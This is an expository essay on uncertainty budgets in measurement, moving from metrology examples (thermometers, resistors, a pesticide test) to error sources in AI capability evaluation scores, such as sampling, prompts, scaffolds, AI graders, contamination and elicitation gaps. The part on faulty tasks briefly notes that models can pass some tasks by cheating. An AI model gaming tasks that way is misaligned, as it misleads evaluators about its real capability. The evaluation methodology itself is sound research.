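A well-founded judgment can be as reliable as a Type A figure calculated from a few readings. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from five readings by about 36%.

Type A and Type B describe how the analyst estimated an uncertainty, and they do not correspond to random and systematic error. A calibration laboratory may estimate the scatter of its readings by a Type A evaluation and print the result on a certificate. Any error that remains in the calibration is then the same in every measurement the customer makes. The customer enters the uncertainty from this error as Type B because its value comes from the certificate.

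The analyst also has to avoid counting an effect twice. The thermometer's display moves in steps of 0.1 °C, so it can round a reading by up to 0.05 °C. This rounding error differs among the five readings, so their scatter already includes it. Adding a separate Type B uncertainty of 0.03 °C for rounding would count it again.

### Combining the entries

An error in one input may change the result a lot or hardly at all. The sensitivity coefficient *c*ᵢ measures this. It is the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the change in the result per unit change in input *i*, while everything else stays the same. If *u*ᵢ is the standard uncertainty of input *i*, the combined standard uncertainty *u* of the result follows from

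*u*² = Σ *c*ᵢ²*u*ᵢ² + 2 Σ *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ,

where the second sum covers each pair of inputs once. The correlation coefficient *r*ᵢⱼ runs from −1 to 1 and describes how far the errors of two inputs move together.

The formula comes from squaring the error in the result, which for small input errors *e*ᵢ is approximately *c*₁*e*₁ + *c*₂*e*₂ + … . The square has one squared term for each input and one cross term for each pair of inputs. Averaging over the values the errors might take turns the squared terms into the first sum and the cross terms into the second. If the errors are independent, the cross terms average to zero and only the first sum remains. Metrologists then say the uncertainties add in quadrature.

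In the falling-body example, the coefficients are *g*/*h* for the height and −2*g*/*t* for the time. If the two errors are independent, dividing by *g*² gives

(*u*(*g*)/*g*)² = (*u*(*h*)/*h*)² + (2*u*(*t*)/*t*)².

An uncertainty of 0.1% in the time contributes twice as much to the uncertainty in the result as one of 0.1% in the height, because the time is squared in the formula. The combined uncertainty is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22%. If nobody can write down the formula, the analyst can find a coefficient by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and measuring how much the result changes.

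Adding uncertainties in quadrature gives the large ones most of the weight. Independent uncertainties of 3 and 1, for example, combine to 3.16. Removing the smaller one lowers the total only to 3, whereas halving the larger one lowers it to 1.8. A budget therefore helps a laboratory decide where to direct its effort.

The formula can fail when the model curves strongly. Bromine has two stable isotopes, and if a share *p* of the atoms is of the lighter kind, the share of two-atom molecules with one atom of each is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This expression peaks at *p* = 0.5, where its slope is zero, so the formula gives an uncertainty of exactly zero there, however poorly the chemist knows *p*. Analysts can instead use a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its distribution and calculates the result, then measures the spread of the results. For *p*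 = 0.500 with a standard uncertainty of 0.005, OIML reports a spread of 0.00007. According to JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), laboratories can use this method to check the simpler formula. The method solves only the mathematical problem, because the computer varies only the inputs that the analyst has put in the model.

### Errors that add directly

Suppose a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same reference resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and then connects them in series. If the ten errors were independent, the uncertainty of the total would be √10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32 ohm. But an error in the reference shifts all ten values by the same amount, so every correlation coefficient is 1 and the right-hand side of the formula becomes a perfect square, (*c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + …)². The uncertainties therefore add directly,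 to 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm, about three times the figure for independent errors.

Partial correlation increases the total uncertainty nearly as much. Suppose the comparison with the reference adds an independent uncertainty of 0.1 ohm to each resistor, so the correlation between any two is only 0.5. The shared part still contributes 1 ohm and the independent parts contribute 0.32 ohm, so the total uncertainty is √(1² + 0.32²) = 1.05 ohms. The shared error dominates because it grows in proportion to the number of resistors, while the independent part grows only with the square root.

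Shared errors can also cancel. A thermometer that reads 0.5 °C too high both indoors and outdoors still gives the right difference between the two temperatures. In the formula, the two sensitivity coefficients have opposite signs, so the correlation term is negative.

The simplest way to handle a shared error is to add its cause to the model as a separate input. In the example, the reference resistor becomes one entry with a sensitivity coefficient of 10, and the other entries are then independent. This requires someone to notice the common cause. JCGM warns against ignoring significant correlations, but also lets analysts set a correlation to zero when they have too little information to estimate it. Setting it to zero makes the stated uncertainty too small when the sensitivity coefficients have the same sign and the unknown correlation is positive.

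Birge's estimate of Planck's constant shows how much this step can achieve. All six of his methods used Millikan's value for the electron's charge, which had a standard uncertainty of about 0.2%. Treated as a shared input, that value alone would have contributed 0.2% to 0.3% to the uncertainty of the average, however many methods Birge combined. His stated standard uncertainty was only about 0.18%. With the shared contribution included, his estimate would have been off by roughly four standard uncertainties instead of nearly seven. The remaining discrepancy came from Millikan's wrong value for the viscosity of air, which the correlation term could not have revealed.

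### Expanding and reporting

An interval of one combined standard uncertainty on either side of the result contains the true value only about two times in three, even if the budget is right and the errors follow a normal distribution. For a wider interval, the laboratory multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor *k*, usually between 2 (about 95% coverage) and 3 (more than 99%), and calls the product the expanded uncertainty.

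Small samples need a larger coverage factor because their standard deviations are uncertain. In the thermometer example, suppose the calibration certificate gives an uncertainty of ±0.2 °C with *k* = 2, which is a standard uncertainty of 0.1 °C. Combining this with the 0.13 °C from the five readings gives √(0.13² + 0.1²) = 0.16 °C. For a five-reading average combined with a well-known calibration, JCGM's method gives a coverage factor of about 2.2 instead of 2. The laboratory would report 23.2 ± 0.4 °C if drift and the warmth of the user's hand are negligible.

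JCGM avoids calling the result a "confidence interval" because in statistics that term applies only when every entry comes from a Type A evaluation. It also cautions that intervals of 99% or more are especially hard to justify because laboratories rarely know much about the tails of their distributions, and the heavy tails in Bailey's data support this caution.

A full report defines the measurand, gives the result with its combined or expanded uncertainty and the coverage factor, and lists the size of every budget entry and how the laboratory estimated it. It also gives the measurement model, the corrections and any correlations. With these details, a reader can replace an entry that turns out to be wrong and recalculate the total without repeating the measurement.

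### A budget for pesticide in food

In *Dark uncertainty* (2012), a brief for the Analytical Methods Committee of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry, Thompson and Ellison use a routine food test to show how a tidy budget can go wrong. A chemist weighs a food sample of mass *m*, extracts the pesticide with a solvent, cleans the extract and makes it up to a volume *v*. An instrument called a chromatograph separates the substances in the extract and records each as a peak, whose area indicates the amount. The chemist compares the pesticide's peak, *I*ₓ, with the peak *I*ₛ from a standard solution of known concentration *c*. The share of pesticide in the food is then

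*x* = (*I*ₓ/*I*ₛ) × *c* × *v*/*m*.

This formula only multiplies and divides, so a 1% error in any quantity changes the result by about 1%, and the relative uncertainties add in quadrature. Thompson and Ellison suggest about 1% for peak areas, about 0.1% for masses and volumes, and well under 1% for the standard solution, for which the table uses 0.5%. They give 5% to 15% for repeatability, which is the scatter in results when a chemist repeats the test on samples with added pesticide. The table uses 10% for this.

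| Source of error | Evaluation | Relative standard uncertainty | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak area, food extract | Type B | 1% | 1.0% |
| Peak area, standard solution | Type B | 1% | 1.0% |
| Concentration of standard solution | Type B | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Volume of extract | Type B | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Mass of food sample | Type B | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Calibration terms combined | – | 1.5% | 2.2% |
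| Repeatability | Type A | 10% | 97.8% |
| Total | – | 10.1% | 100% |
| Losses during extraction | Not in the model | No figure | None |

The five calibration terms combine to 1.5%, at the lower end of the 1.5% to 2% that Thompson and Ellison give. On their own, they would understate even the visible scatter several times over. With repeatability included, the total is about 10%, and the calibration terms hardly matter. (The scatter already includes some of the variation in peak areas, but removing the double count would change the total by only about 0.1 percentage points.) The budget thus correctly shows that better glassware is not worth the money.

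But the last line may be the most important. The solvent may not extract all the pesticide, and some of what it does extract can evaporate, break down or stick to the cleaning material. The formula omits these losses and assumes that all the pesticide reaches the instrument. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because the runs will still agree if each loses about the same share. Thompson and Ellison call the model "woefully incomplete" and note that such losses can cause very large biases.

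Suppose the laboratory reports 0.50 mg of pesticide per kilogram of food. With a standard uncertainty of 10% and a coverage factor of 2, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60 mg/kg. If the extraction recovers only 70% of the pesticide, the true value is about 0.71 mg/kg (0.50/0.7), well above the interval.

The laboratory can improve the model by dividing the result by a recovery factor *R*, the share of the pesticide that reaches the instrument. OIML's version of the model includes this factor and two others, one for uneven samples and one for variation between runs. If a test on a reference material gives *R* = 0.70 with a relative standard uncertainty of 10%, the corrected result is 0.71. Its relative standard uncertainty rises to √(10.1² + 10²) = 14%, and the interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.92. The first budget gave a narrower interval because it treated the recovery as exactly 100%.

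Even this correction may be wrong. Chemists often measure recovery by adding a known amount of pesticide to a sample and checking how much they get back. The added pesticide may be less tightly bound to the food than the pesticide already there, in which case the solvent removes it more easily and the test overstates recovery. Thompson and Ellison therefore advise testing recovery on difficult materials as well as easy ones. They think the main weakness of building a budget from its parts is that chemists often know too little about the largest effects to include them in the model. Estimates based on the scatter between laboratories include some of these missing effects.

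### What the GUM leaves outside the budget

Any experienced chemist knows that extraction loses some pesticide, so a laboratory can at least make a rough Type B estimate of the loss. It cannot do the same for an effect that nobody suspects. JCGM notes, immediately after its checklist of sources, that "an unrecognized systematic effect cannot be taken into account" when a laboratory evaluates its uncertainty, but that it still contributes to the error. OIML repeats the point for measurement models.

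The budget can therefore include only errors that the analysts have thought of. They can include a suspected offset without measuring it if they can estimate how large it might be, but they will leave out an offset that hasn't occurred to them, even if it is larger than all the other entries together. If two equally careful laboratories use the same instrument and one misses an effect that the other has thought of, the one that misses it will often state the smaller uncertainty.

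This also limits what a stated 95% means. JCGM describes uncertainty as an estimate of how close the result is to the best value consistent with present knowledge, which may be far from the true value. It adds that users can treat the combined uncertainty as a reliable measure of the possible error only if they have good reason to believe that the laboratory has not overlooked a significant effect. The calculation does not provide that reason. A budget that omits an important effect has the same form as a complete one, usually with a smaller total.

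JCGM recommends that laboratories look for missing effects by varying the inputs as widely as is practical, regularly measuring an object whose value they know, and revising the model when an independent measurement disagrees. It regards the uncertainty of the method itself as perhaps the hardest to evaluate, because other methods, some not yet invented, might give systematically different results that seem just as valid. But the procedure has no entry for effects that these checks miss, and JCGM prefers realistic figures to deliberately large, "safe" ones. Anyone who wants to allow for such effects has to estimate their size from evidence outside the budget.

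## Listing and sizing the errors in an AI capability score

An uncertainty budget for an AI capability score starts by defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured, as it does for a steel bar or a pesticide test. Suppose a model passes 80% of 400 test tasks. Evaluators may want to know how often it succeeds on these tasks, how often it would succeed on all tasks of this kind, or how much harm someone could do with it. Each quantity needs its own budget, because an error in one may not matter for another.

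### What the score is meant to measure

*New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US standards institute NIST of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. An unlucky choice of questions causes error in an estimate of generalized accuracy, but not in an estimate of benchmark accuracy.

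Let *x* be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. Over a population of questions, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is Var(*x*) + *m*, where *m* is the average of *x*(1 − *x*). Var(*x*) comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and *m* from luck in each attempt. If evaluators draw *n* questions and let the model attempt each one *K* times, the standard errors are

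√((Var(*x*) + *m*/*K*)/*n*) for generalized accuracy and √(*m*/(*Kn*)) for benchmark accuracy.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked through a case in which *x* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then Var(*x*) is 1/12 and *m* is 1/6, which gives these standard errors for 400 questions:

| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy (points) | Generalized accuracy (points) |
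|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 |

Most evaluators divide the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, which in the first row gives 2.5 points whichever quantity they are estimating. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

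NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which usually set the log-odds of a correct answer to the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The estimates of generalized accuracy hardly changed, but the intervals became narrower. This gain depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. The method also shows whether adding questions or repeating them would reduce uncertainty more. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, results varied more between questions, so adding questions would help most. When judging whether arguments are valid, the models were less consistent on the same question, so repeated attempts would help more.

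Safety cases usually need the third quantity, which concerns what a model can do outside the test. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy on maths problems. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score is evidence of ability only under some theory of how ability produces answers. An average score treats all questions as equally informative, whereas item response theory, a method from educational testing, accounts for their difficulty. When Jo and Wilson applied both methods to seven open models, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions.

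The definition of the measurand also has to include the number of attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview ten times on the same 500 software problems. It solved an average of 34.4% of them per attempt. They estimated from these runs that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. An attacker who can check the result and try again would have a success rate close to 52.9%.

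### Sampling of tasks and runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent) and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Ten runs per combination made 60,000 attempts in total. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which should make a model deterministic, with standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. Small numerical differences in the software that runs the model can change an early word, and the attempts then develop into different solutions.

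DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run on 500 tasks. The square of 1.5 is about half the square of 2.1, so variation between runs accounts for about half the variance and the choice of tasks for the other half. Averaging ten runs would therefore reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy only from 2.1 to about 1.6 points.

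Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour. When Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero, DeepSWE-preview's score in one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. If the measurand was the model's performance at its normal setting, an evaluator who did this to get a steadier score would have introduced an 11-point bias.

The usual formula also fails in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true success rates and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Coverage was even lower with fewer questions, and the bootstrap did not fix the problem. When a model fails every task, as can happen in a dangerous-capability evaluation, both methods give an interval of 0% to 0%, however few the tasks.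 The paper recommends either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. For a model that passes 0 of 20 tasks, both put the upper limit at about 16%.

Questions that belong together need a further adjustment. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 maths problems in ten languages each, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in others. Miller's formula for this adds a correlation term like the one in the GUM:

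SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If each group has *g* questions and scores within a group have an average correlation of *r*, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*g* − 1)*r*.

Miller measured the effect on Anthropic models. For MGSM, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, a factor of 1.88, which implies an *r* of about 0.28. The 2,500 questions therefore provide as much information as about 700 independent ones. The standard error was 3.05 times as large for DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.10 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test. Bowyer and colleagues found that the adjusted intervals are still too narrow for small tests.

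Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than measuring either alone might suggest. The variance of the difference is

Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

and the last term is large when the two models find the same questions hard. Miller recommended this paired comparison, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, later measured how much it helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing. With pairing they must differ by 8 points, and by only 2 to 4 if evaluators also average many answers to each problem. Wang found that luck in the answers usually outweighs the choice of questions in paired comparisons, so averaging is often worth the cost. Pairing helps a developer show that a new model is no more capable than an old one. It does nothing for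 a comparison with a fixed threshold.

### Prompts, scaffolds and computing resources

Jo and Wilson treat a score as the sum of the model's ability on an item, separate shifts due to the wording, settings and context, and random noise. Human test-takers' reactions to wording may average out over a long exam, but the shifts in an AI benchmark may not, because one team usually writes every item in one wording and a similar style.

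*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates that prompt wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in single answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, against 43.4% for differences between items. But averaging over more items reduces the error from item differences, not the error from a prompt wording that all the items share. If all of the 0.5% is a shift common to every item, and the model scores 80%, the shift's standard deviation is √(0.005 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. That is more than the 2.0 points from sampling 400 tasks. Evaluators can reduce this error by averaging over several wordings.

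Messing calls these estimates a lower bound, because an AI model wrote the alternative wordings as paraphrases of one original. Messing cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that formatting alone could move accuracy by as much as 76 points. With three wordings, Messing's corrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, because three are too few to estimate the spread well.

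In Messing's analysis, ordinary standard errors on MMLU were 57% too small, so evaluators would have to multiply them by about 2.3. The corrected figure also includes differences between the three models tested, so it overstates the problem for a test of one specific model. For each model's own average, the ordinary intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

Scaffolds can have a far larger effect. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained with the elaborate scaffold, scored 3 points higher with it than with the minimal one. The effect evidently depends on the pairing of model and scaffold, so evaluators can't use a correction measured on another model. If the measurand specifies the scaffold, they need no entry for it. If it doesn't, and they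 treat Devstral-2's two results as the outer limits, the standard uncertainty is half the gap divided by √3, or 8.3 points. That symmetric entry would be wrong for a claim about the most a model can do, because a poor scaffold can only make a model look less capable than it is.

An agent's score also depends on the computing resources available to it. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, at six resource levels. Scores differed by 6 points between the best- and worst-equipped setups. Treating those two scores as outer limits gives a standard uncertainty of 3/√3 = 1.7 points. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the model. Beyond that, it helped models solve tasks they could not solve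 before. The definition of the measurand should therefore specify a resource level, and the budget should cover only spurious failures at that level.

### AI graders

Many tests use a second AI model, often called a judge, to grade the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes such a grader by two rates. It passes a share *q*₁ of the correct answers and rejects a share *q*₀ of the wrong ones. If the true success rate is θ, the expected score is

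*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

When both rates are 90%, a model with a true success rate of 10% scores 18%, and one with 85% scores 78%. The same grader thus makes weak models look stronger and strong models look weaker. Solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/*J*, where *J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1.

*J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

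The developer in the earlier example has a danger threshold of 85% and a score of 80% on 400 tasks. With *q*₁ = *q*₀ = 0.9, *J* is 0.8 and the corrected score is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%, which is above the threshold. Dividing by *J* also raises the standard error from sampling to 2.0/0.8 = 2.5 points. The two rates are also uncertain, each with a standard error of 3 points if experts estimated it from 100 hand-graded answers. Their sensitivity coefficients are θ/*J* in size for *q*₁ and (1 − θ)/*J* for *q*₀, so they contribute 3.3 and 0.5 points. The total standard error is √(2.5² + 3.3² + 0.5²) = 4.2 points, and hand-grading more correct answers would reduce this total more than adding tasks would.

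This correction fails if the experts measured the rates on another model's answers. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher, but one AI grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 17 points. Correcting both models with the same rates increased the false gap to 33 points. The grader's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Developers who calibrate a grader on an older model and use it on a new one risk the same mistake.

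A different problem arises when the grader gives marks on a scale. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, models the mark that grader *j* gives system *s* on item *i* as

*X* = μ + ν_s + ν_i + ν_j + ν_si + ν_sj + ν_ij + ν_sij + *e*.

The first three ν terms are the system's quality, the item's easiness and the grader's general leniency. The other ν terms are interactions, and *e* is noise between runs. The system-by-judge term, ν_sj, is any extra leniency or severity of one grader toward one system, perhaps because of the system's style.

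Now average the marks over *n*ᵢ items, *n*ⱼ graders and *n*ᵣ runs. The term ν_si takes a new value for each item, so its variance falls to σ²_si/*n*ᵢ. But ν_sj has no item in its index. The same number enters the mark on every item, and averaging over items returns it unchanged. Its variance falls only with the number of graders. If two systems face the same items and graders, ν_i, ν_j and ν_ij cancel, and the variance of the difference between their averages is twice

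σ²_δ = σ²_si/*n*ᵢ + σ²_sj/*n*ⱼ + σ²_sij/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²_e/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ).

With one grader and unlimited items, σ²_sj remains. The smallest difference that would be significant is then 1.96 × √(2σ²_sj), however long the test.

Anand estimated these terms from 350,000 judgments, in which nine AI graders scored 42 systems from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the smallest significant difference with one grader was 0.63 points at 30 items and 0.54 at 80. Anand's variances imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited items. Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers, and all were smaller than 0.54 points.

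The same terms determine reliability, the share of the variance in average marks that comes from real differences between systems. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. The table shows the highest reliability one grader can reach with unlimited items, for all nine graders and for the six current ones, which exclude an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate.

| Items from | Ceiling, all nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.8 with 30 items (all nine / six current) |
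|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 (just below) | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's own selection | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 / 1 |

Evaluators can use far fewer graders if they give them better instructions. With MT-Bench's own marking scheme, which includes reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data, and the number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3. When graders only had to choose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.99. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, so evaluators have to run each pair in both orders.

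Anand's formula is for comparing systems, where the error terms shared by both systems cancel. They do not cancel when one system is compared with a fixed threshold, so the variance also includes σ²_i/*n*ᵢ + σ²_j/*n*ⱼ + σ²_ij/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ). The grader's general leniency, σ²_j, is another source of error that adding items cannot reduce.

Messing's results seem to conflict with this. Three AI graders classified 141 answers as safe or unsafe, and 44% of the variance came from disagreements about particular answers. Messing concluded that doubling the number of items would help most, cutting the variance by 39%. But the two analyses have different measurands. Messing treats the choice of graders as fixed, so a grader's general leniency is part of the measurand, and disagreements about particular answers average out over items. For a claim about whether a model is really safe, leniency is an error,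 so Anand's approach is the right one.

A larger panel of graders helps only if their errors are independent. Anand found that open-weight graders from different model families disagreed roughly twice as much as graders from the same family. Adding graders does not remove errors that they all share. On summaries that experts had also marked, a larger panel and more items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

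Even the estimate of random noise can be wrong. In Anand's first attempt to measure it, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were stored copies of earlier replies, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

### Faulty tasks, training on test items and the gap to real use

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed faulty tasks, reset time and computing limits, and dropped tasks that had become too easy. It removed eight of the 74 tasks and revised 20, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page. These figures don't show how many tasks were faulty or how much the faults had changed the scores.

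Until evaluators have checked a sample of their tasks, they can use a Type B estimate. Suppose they judge that between 0% and 5% of the tasks are impossible. If the score is 80%, the success rate on the sound tasks is between 80% and 84.2% (80/0.95). Because impossible tasks can only lower the score, evaluators should add half the range, 2.1 points, to the score and enter 4.2/√12 = 1.2 points in the budget as the standard uncertainty. Tasks that a model can pass by cheating need a correction in the other direction, which can be large, as METR's three scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

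Models may also have seen test items, or close copies, during training. Keller and colleagues list the degree of this overlap as an open question, and no general figure exists for its effect on scores. In a related result, Singh and colleagues (2025, cited by Messing) found that access to data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, improved models' performance on similar questions by up to 112%, without matching gains on other benchmarks. Overlap raises capability scores, so it makes a verdict of "below the threshold" more cautious. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, however, it would make the model look safer than it is.

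The gap between test and use is even harder to size. Keller and colleagues ask how well tests before release predict a model's risks afterwards, and a budget can't include a figure for this gap until someone has compared the test results with what happens after release. Human intuition is a poor substitute for that comparison. NIST found that the difficulty labels question writers had assigned on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. An expert who finds the real task only slightly harder than the test may therefore be wrong about how well a model will do on it.

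### A template budget

The last column below gives standard uncertainties for a single run of a 400-task test with a score near 80%. Several of these values come from other benchmarks, so evaluators should replace them with their own measurements where they can.

| Source of error | Evaluation | Size found so far | Example entry (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and luck in runs | Type A | Single runs differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points | 2.0 |
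| Related tasks | Type A | Standard error 1.1 to 3.05 times as large | Multiplies the line above |
| Prompt wording | Type A with several wordings, otherwise Type B | 0.5% of variance on MMLU | 2.8 |
| Computing resources | Type B | 6 points between extremes | 1.7 |
| Scaffold | Type B | 3 and 29 points for two models | None if the measurand names it, otherwise 8.3 |
| AI grader's error rates | Type A with hand-graded answers | *J* from 0.09 to 0.67 | 3.3 after correction, none if there is no AI grader |
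| Faulty tasks | Type B, or Type A after a review | 28 of 74 tasks removed or revised, not all for faults | 1.2 after correction |
| Training on test items | Not yet measurable | – | No figure |
| Gap between test and real use | Not yet measurable | – | No figure |

If the tasks are unrelated, the measurand names the scaffold and there is no AI grader, the entries combine to √(2.0² + 2.8² + 1.7² + 1.2²) = 4.0 points, twice the usual standard error. If the measurand does not specify a scaffold, the total is 9.2 points.

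Several lines of the budget overlap. The standard error from a single run already includes random variation between runs, so adding the 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for it would count it twice. The standard error also includes a grader's random slips on individual answers, so the grader line should cover only the grader's overall error rates. Differences in wording from task to task are part of the scatter between tasks, so the prompt line should cover only instructions that all tasks share. Messing's corrected standard errors combine the errors from items, wording and, where an AI model does the grading, graders, so they replace those lines.

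Other overlaps depend on how evaluators classify a failure. A task may run out of time because it is faulty, the computer is too slow, or the scaffold wastes time. An automated test that rejects a good solution could be listed under faulty tasks or under grading. Evaluators can put each failure under any heading that fits, provided they use only one. The two lines without figures also overlap, because training on test items is one reason a model may do worse in use than in the test. Comparing test scores directly with results in use would cover both.

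## Allowing for capability that a test fails to bring out

Evaluators try to get a model's best performance by choosing its prompt, tools, extra training and computing time. AI researchers call this elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the model could achieve with better elicitation. A bad prompt or a short time limit can hide an ability the model has but rarely makes it look more able than it is, so errors in elicitation mostly underestimate ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI for cyberattacks, calls a developer's capability evaluation a lower bound for this reason.

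A symmetric error bar misrepresents the error from failing to bring out a model's full capability, as it does any bias whose direction is known. If a model scores 40% and its evaluators think the test could have missed anything from 0 to 20 points, their best estimate is 50%, and they have no reason to widen the interval below 40%.

Other errors can still bias the final verdict in either direction. For example, training on test items raises scores, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether current chemical and biological evaluations understate or overstate risk. The one-sided correction covers only elicitation and needs its own line in the budget.

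### How much more computing time adds

The best measurements of the gap come from giving models more computing time. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. They raised the token limits, replaced older parts of long attempts with summaries so the model could keep going, and let it submit new answers. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right.

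| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
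| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits. McFadyen and colleagues see little room for improvement on TerminalBench beyond the usual limit, but they raised that limit by only 37%. Per tenfold increase, scores rose almost as fast as on FrontierMath. HealthBench is more convincing evidence of little room for improvement, because scores hardly moved when the limit rose more than 600-fold.

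Cyberattack tasks show the largest gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a time horizon for these tasks like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had published uncertainty intervals for time horizons at the lower limit by resampling tasks and runs, but this method cannot measure how much a larger token budget would add.

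A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found that the tokens needed grow roughly with human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

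The gap also depends on the model. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an experiment with the security company Irregular, models released in November 2025 made better use of large token budgets than earlier models did. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A correction measured on older models is therefore likely to be too small for newer ones.

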